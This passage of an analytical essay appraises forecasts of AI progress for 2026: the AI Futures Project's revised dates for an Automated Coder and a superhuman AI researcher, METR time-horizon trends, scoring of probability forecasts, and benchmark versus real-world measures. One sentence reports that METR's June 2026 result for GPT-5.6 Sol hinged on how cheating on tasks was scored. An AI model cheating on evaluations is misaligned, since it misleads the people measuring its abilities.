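By the summer of 2026 the grade had improved to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the working figure. It improved partly because the AI Futures Project stopped scoring some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best model had gained only 2.5 of the 13 points predicted.

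The authors use the grade to make a new forecast by stretching the scenario's calendar. At 75% speed, an event set 20 months after publication takes about 27 months, which moves it from the end of 2026 to mid-2027. This is a sensible way to use a detailed forecast, but it assumes that reality stays at the same fraction of the scenario's speed, and the scenario's horizons grow superexponentially. A central version of the authors' 2025 model puts the 80% horizon at about 120 hours, or three work-weeks, at the end of 2026. The current trend would give 17 hours, which is nearly three doublings short. So a measure that was on pace in February could be well behind by December even if actual progress did not slow.

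The authors also graded their scenario and found most of it on track for 2025. That is weaker evidence, because they were grading their own work and many of the statements were vague. They recorded some misses, including the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which was zero to two months, not the three to nine the scenario predicted.

### Why the authors' dates kept moving

The AI Futures Project's main milestone, the Automated Coder, has to replace a company's entire programming staff, which is much harder than finishing a multi-day project. Its forecast revisions are still informative because the group explained the reasons for each one.

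| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| 10 November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Forecast dates moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI in the years before then.

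The April revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mostly followed METR's data. It switched to TH1.1, added three new models including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a straight trend, that removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. So roughly a third of his 18-month change came from his judgment about the horizon an Automated Coder needs rather than from measurements of horizons.

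This weakness, and the model's heavy dependence on whether horizons grow superexponentially, led to the August revision. The authors added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, their favourite, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady pace:

wait = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

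Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that marks the arrival of the Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time of the gain, which is the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The uplift formula's date is quite sensitive to the figure used for today's uplift. It would be September 2027 if today's uplift were 4, the average Anthropic's staff had reported in April, and May 2029 if it were 1.2, the upper end of what METR's more recent trial found.

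The November revision was much larger, and METR's report on Anthropic was its biggest single cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect that 2027 will bring a superhuman AI researcher, one good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers. Their various methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The December 2025 model had moved their dates later partly because they doubted that AI would help this much before full automation, and the new evidence counts against that assumption.

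How much a forecaster should update on METR's report depends on the evidence that Anthropic removed from it. Even Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, agrees that the debate badly needs more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If the figure were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's plausible range, there would have been nothing for the August model to explain.

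Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are now overreacting, and thinks they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on evidence that was already public. For example, he notes elsewhere that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

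A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Three moves in a row towards earlier dates are therefore a hint that the authors were reacting too slowly in 2026, but only a slight one, because three random moves would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

### Which side the errors fell on

Where forecasters gave a range or a probability for horizons or the pace of progress in 2026, the results have mostly been at the fast end. Cotra gave a 20% chance that horizons would exceed 40 hours, and on the current trend they will. The 1.7-fold speed-up was given less than a 4% chance. The METR staff's poll did better. Probability forecasts are commonly measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. If horizons have passed both of the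 poll's thresholds, it scores 0.10 for 16 hours and 0.50 for 32 hours. The average of 0.30 is a little worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

These outcomes are weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate the pace of progress. They all depend on growth having been much faster since 2024 than before, and the poll's two thresholds aren't separate events, since a horizon above 32 hours is also above 16. A year earlier, the same kind of scoring would have shown forecasters expecting too much progress. McLau's 60% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem scores 0.36, worse than the poll.

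The type of measure explains part of the difference. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and its growth usually slows well before that, particularly when some of the problems are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters who extend recent gains will then tend to overshoot. A time horizon has no upper limit, so it can fully reflect faster progress, and forecasts based on a long-run average will then be too low.

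Extrapolating a trend predicted time horizons better than judgement did, but only if the forecaster picked a recent trend. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon on TH1.1 gives about 15 hours by early September 2026 with a doubling time of 196 days, 24 hours with 131 days, and 48 hours with 89 days. The reported figure of about 40 hours lies between the last two. METR published all three doubling times two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so she couldn't have used them. She added a few hours to the long-run trend, which corrected only a small part of its error.

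Two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores were too high by a similar amount, six or seven points. The method that Pimpale and colleagues built on chatbot ratings predicted 87% for January 2026, and the people in Sage's survey predicted 88% for December 2025.

Forecasters can also have good reasons to doubt a trend and still be too sceptical. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought it unlikely that agents would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. He also thought that most routes to full automation of AI research by then would need a trend-breaking breakthrough. To reach a work-month by that date, the 80% horizon would have to double 5.75 times in the 634 days after Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 result. That is one doubling every 110 days, the same pace reported for TH2. The outcome Greenblatt considered unlikely is therefore now about an even bet for METR's tasks,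 before allowing for delays.

### Benchmark forecasts and real projects

Forecasts that match METR's chart have not so far accurately predicted work inside companies. By its authors' corrected line, *AI 2027* was on pace for 80% horizons in early 2026. Yet Naam finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that agents complete at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. Part of the overestimate comes from the chart error that the authors later corrected, and part from the gap between benchmarks and real work, which they had expected.

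Respondents to Sage's survey underestimated the leading companies' 2025 revenue by about half, but overestimated benchmark results. Cotra remarked that the usual complaint is the opposite, that people underrate progress on benchmarks and overrate how useful the models are. The two findings are compatible, because customers will pay for an agent that fails most long tasks if it saves them enough time on short ones. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how often agents succeed at multi-day projects.

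Few people have made forecasts about whole projects that others could check. In January, Cotra was about 80% confident that by the end of 2026 an AI could turn a one-paragraph description into a simple illustrated story game with at least two hours of play. She was equally confident that AI still couldn't make a ten-hour text adventure as good as the much-admired *Counterfeit Monkey* by then. These questions are closer to what a customer wants than a time horizon in hours. However, the answers depend on taste and on how much money the AI may spend, and Cotra planned to rely on her friends' best judgement where a test would cost too much.

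### Forecasts that nobody can score

METR's staff anticipated the measurement problem. In the same poll, they gave only about a 60% chance that their question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. In June 2026, the answer briefly depended on how METR scored cheating, which determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far below or far above the 32-hour threshold.

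Cotra's forecast was also hard to check from the start. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, contains her whole range for the year, so even a perfectly timed result from TH1.1 couldn't have shown whether she was right. TH2 makes a check possible, but its results combine progress by the models with the effect of changing the tasks. The unit may also change. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, because big projects can be divided among people. A project that takes one person a year might take a team a month, so a forecast in one unit couldn't be checked against results in the other.

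Some forecasts are now conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has predicted what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, whereas readers could have taken its earlier dates as unconditional predictions. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition makes the forecast clearer for someone deciding whether to support a slowdown. But if the companies agree in early 2027 to slow down, nobody will be able to establish whether a superhuman researcher would otherwise have arrived that year.
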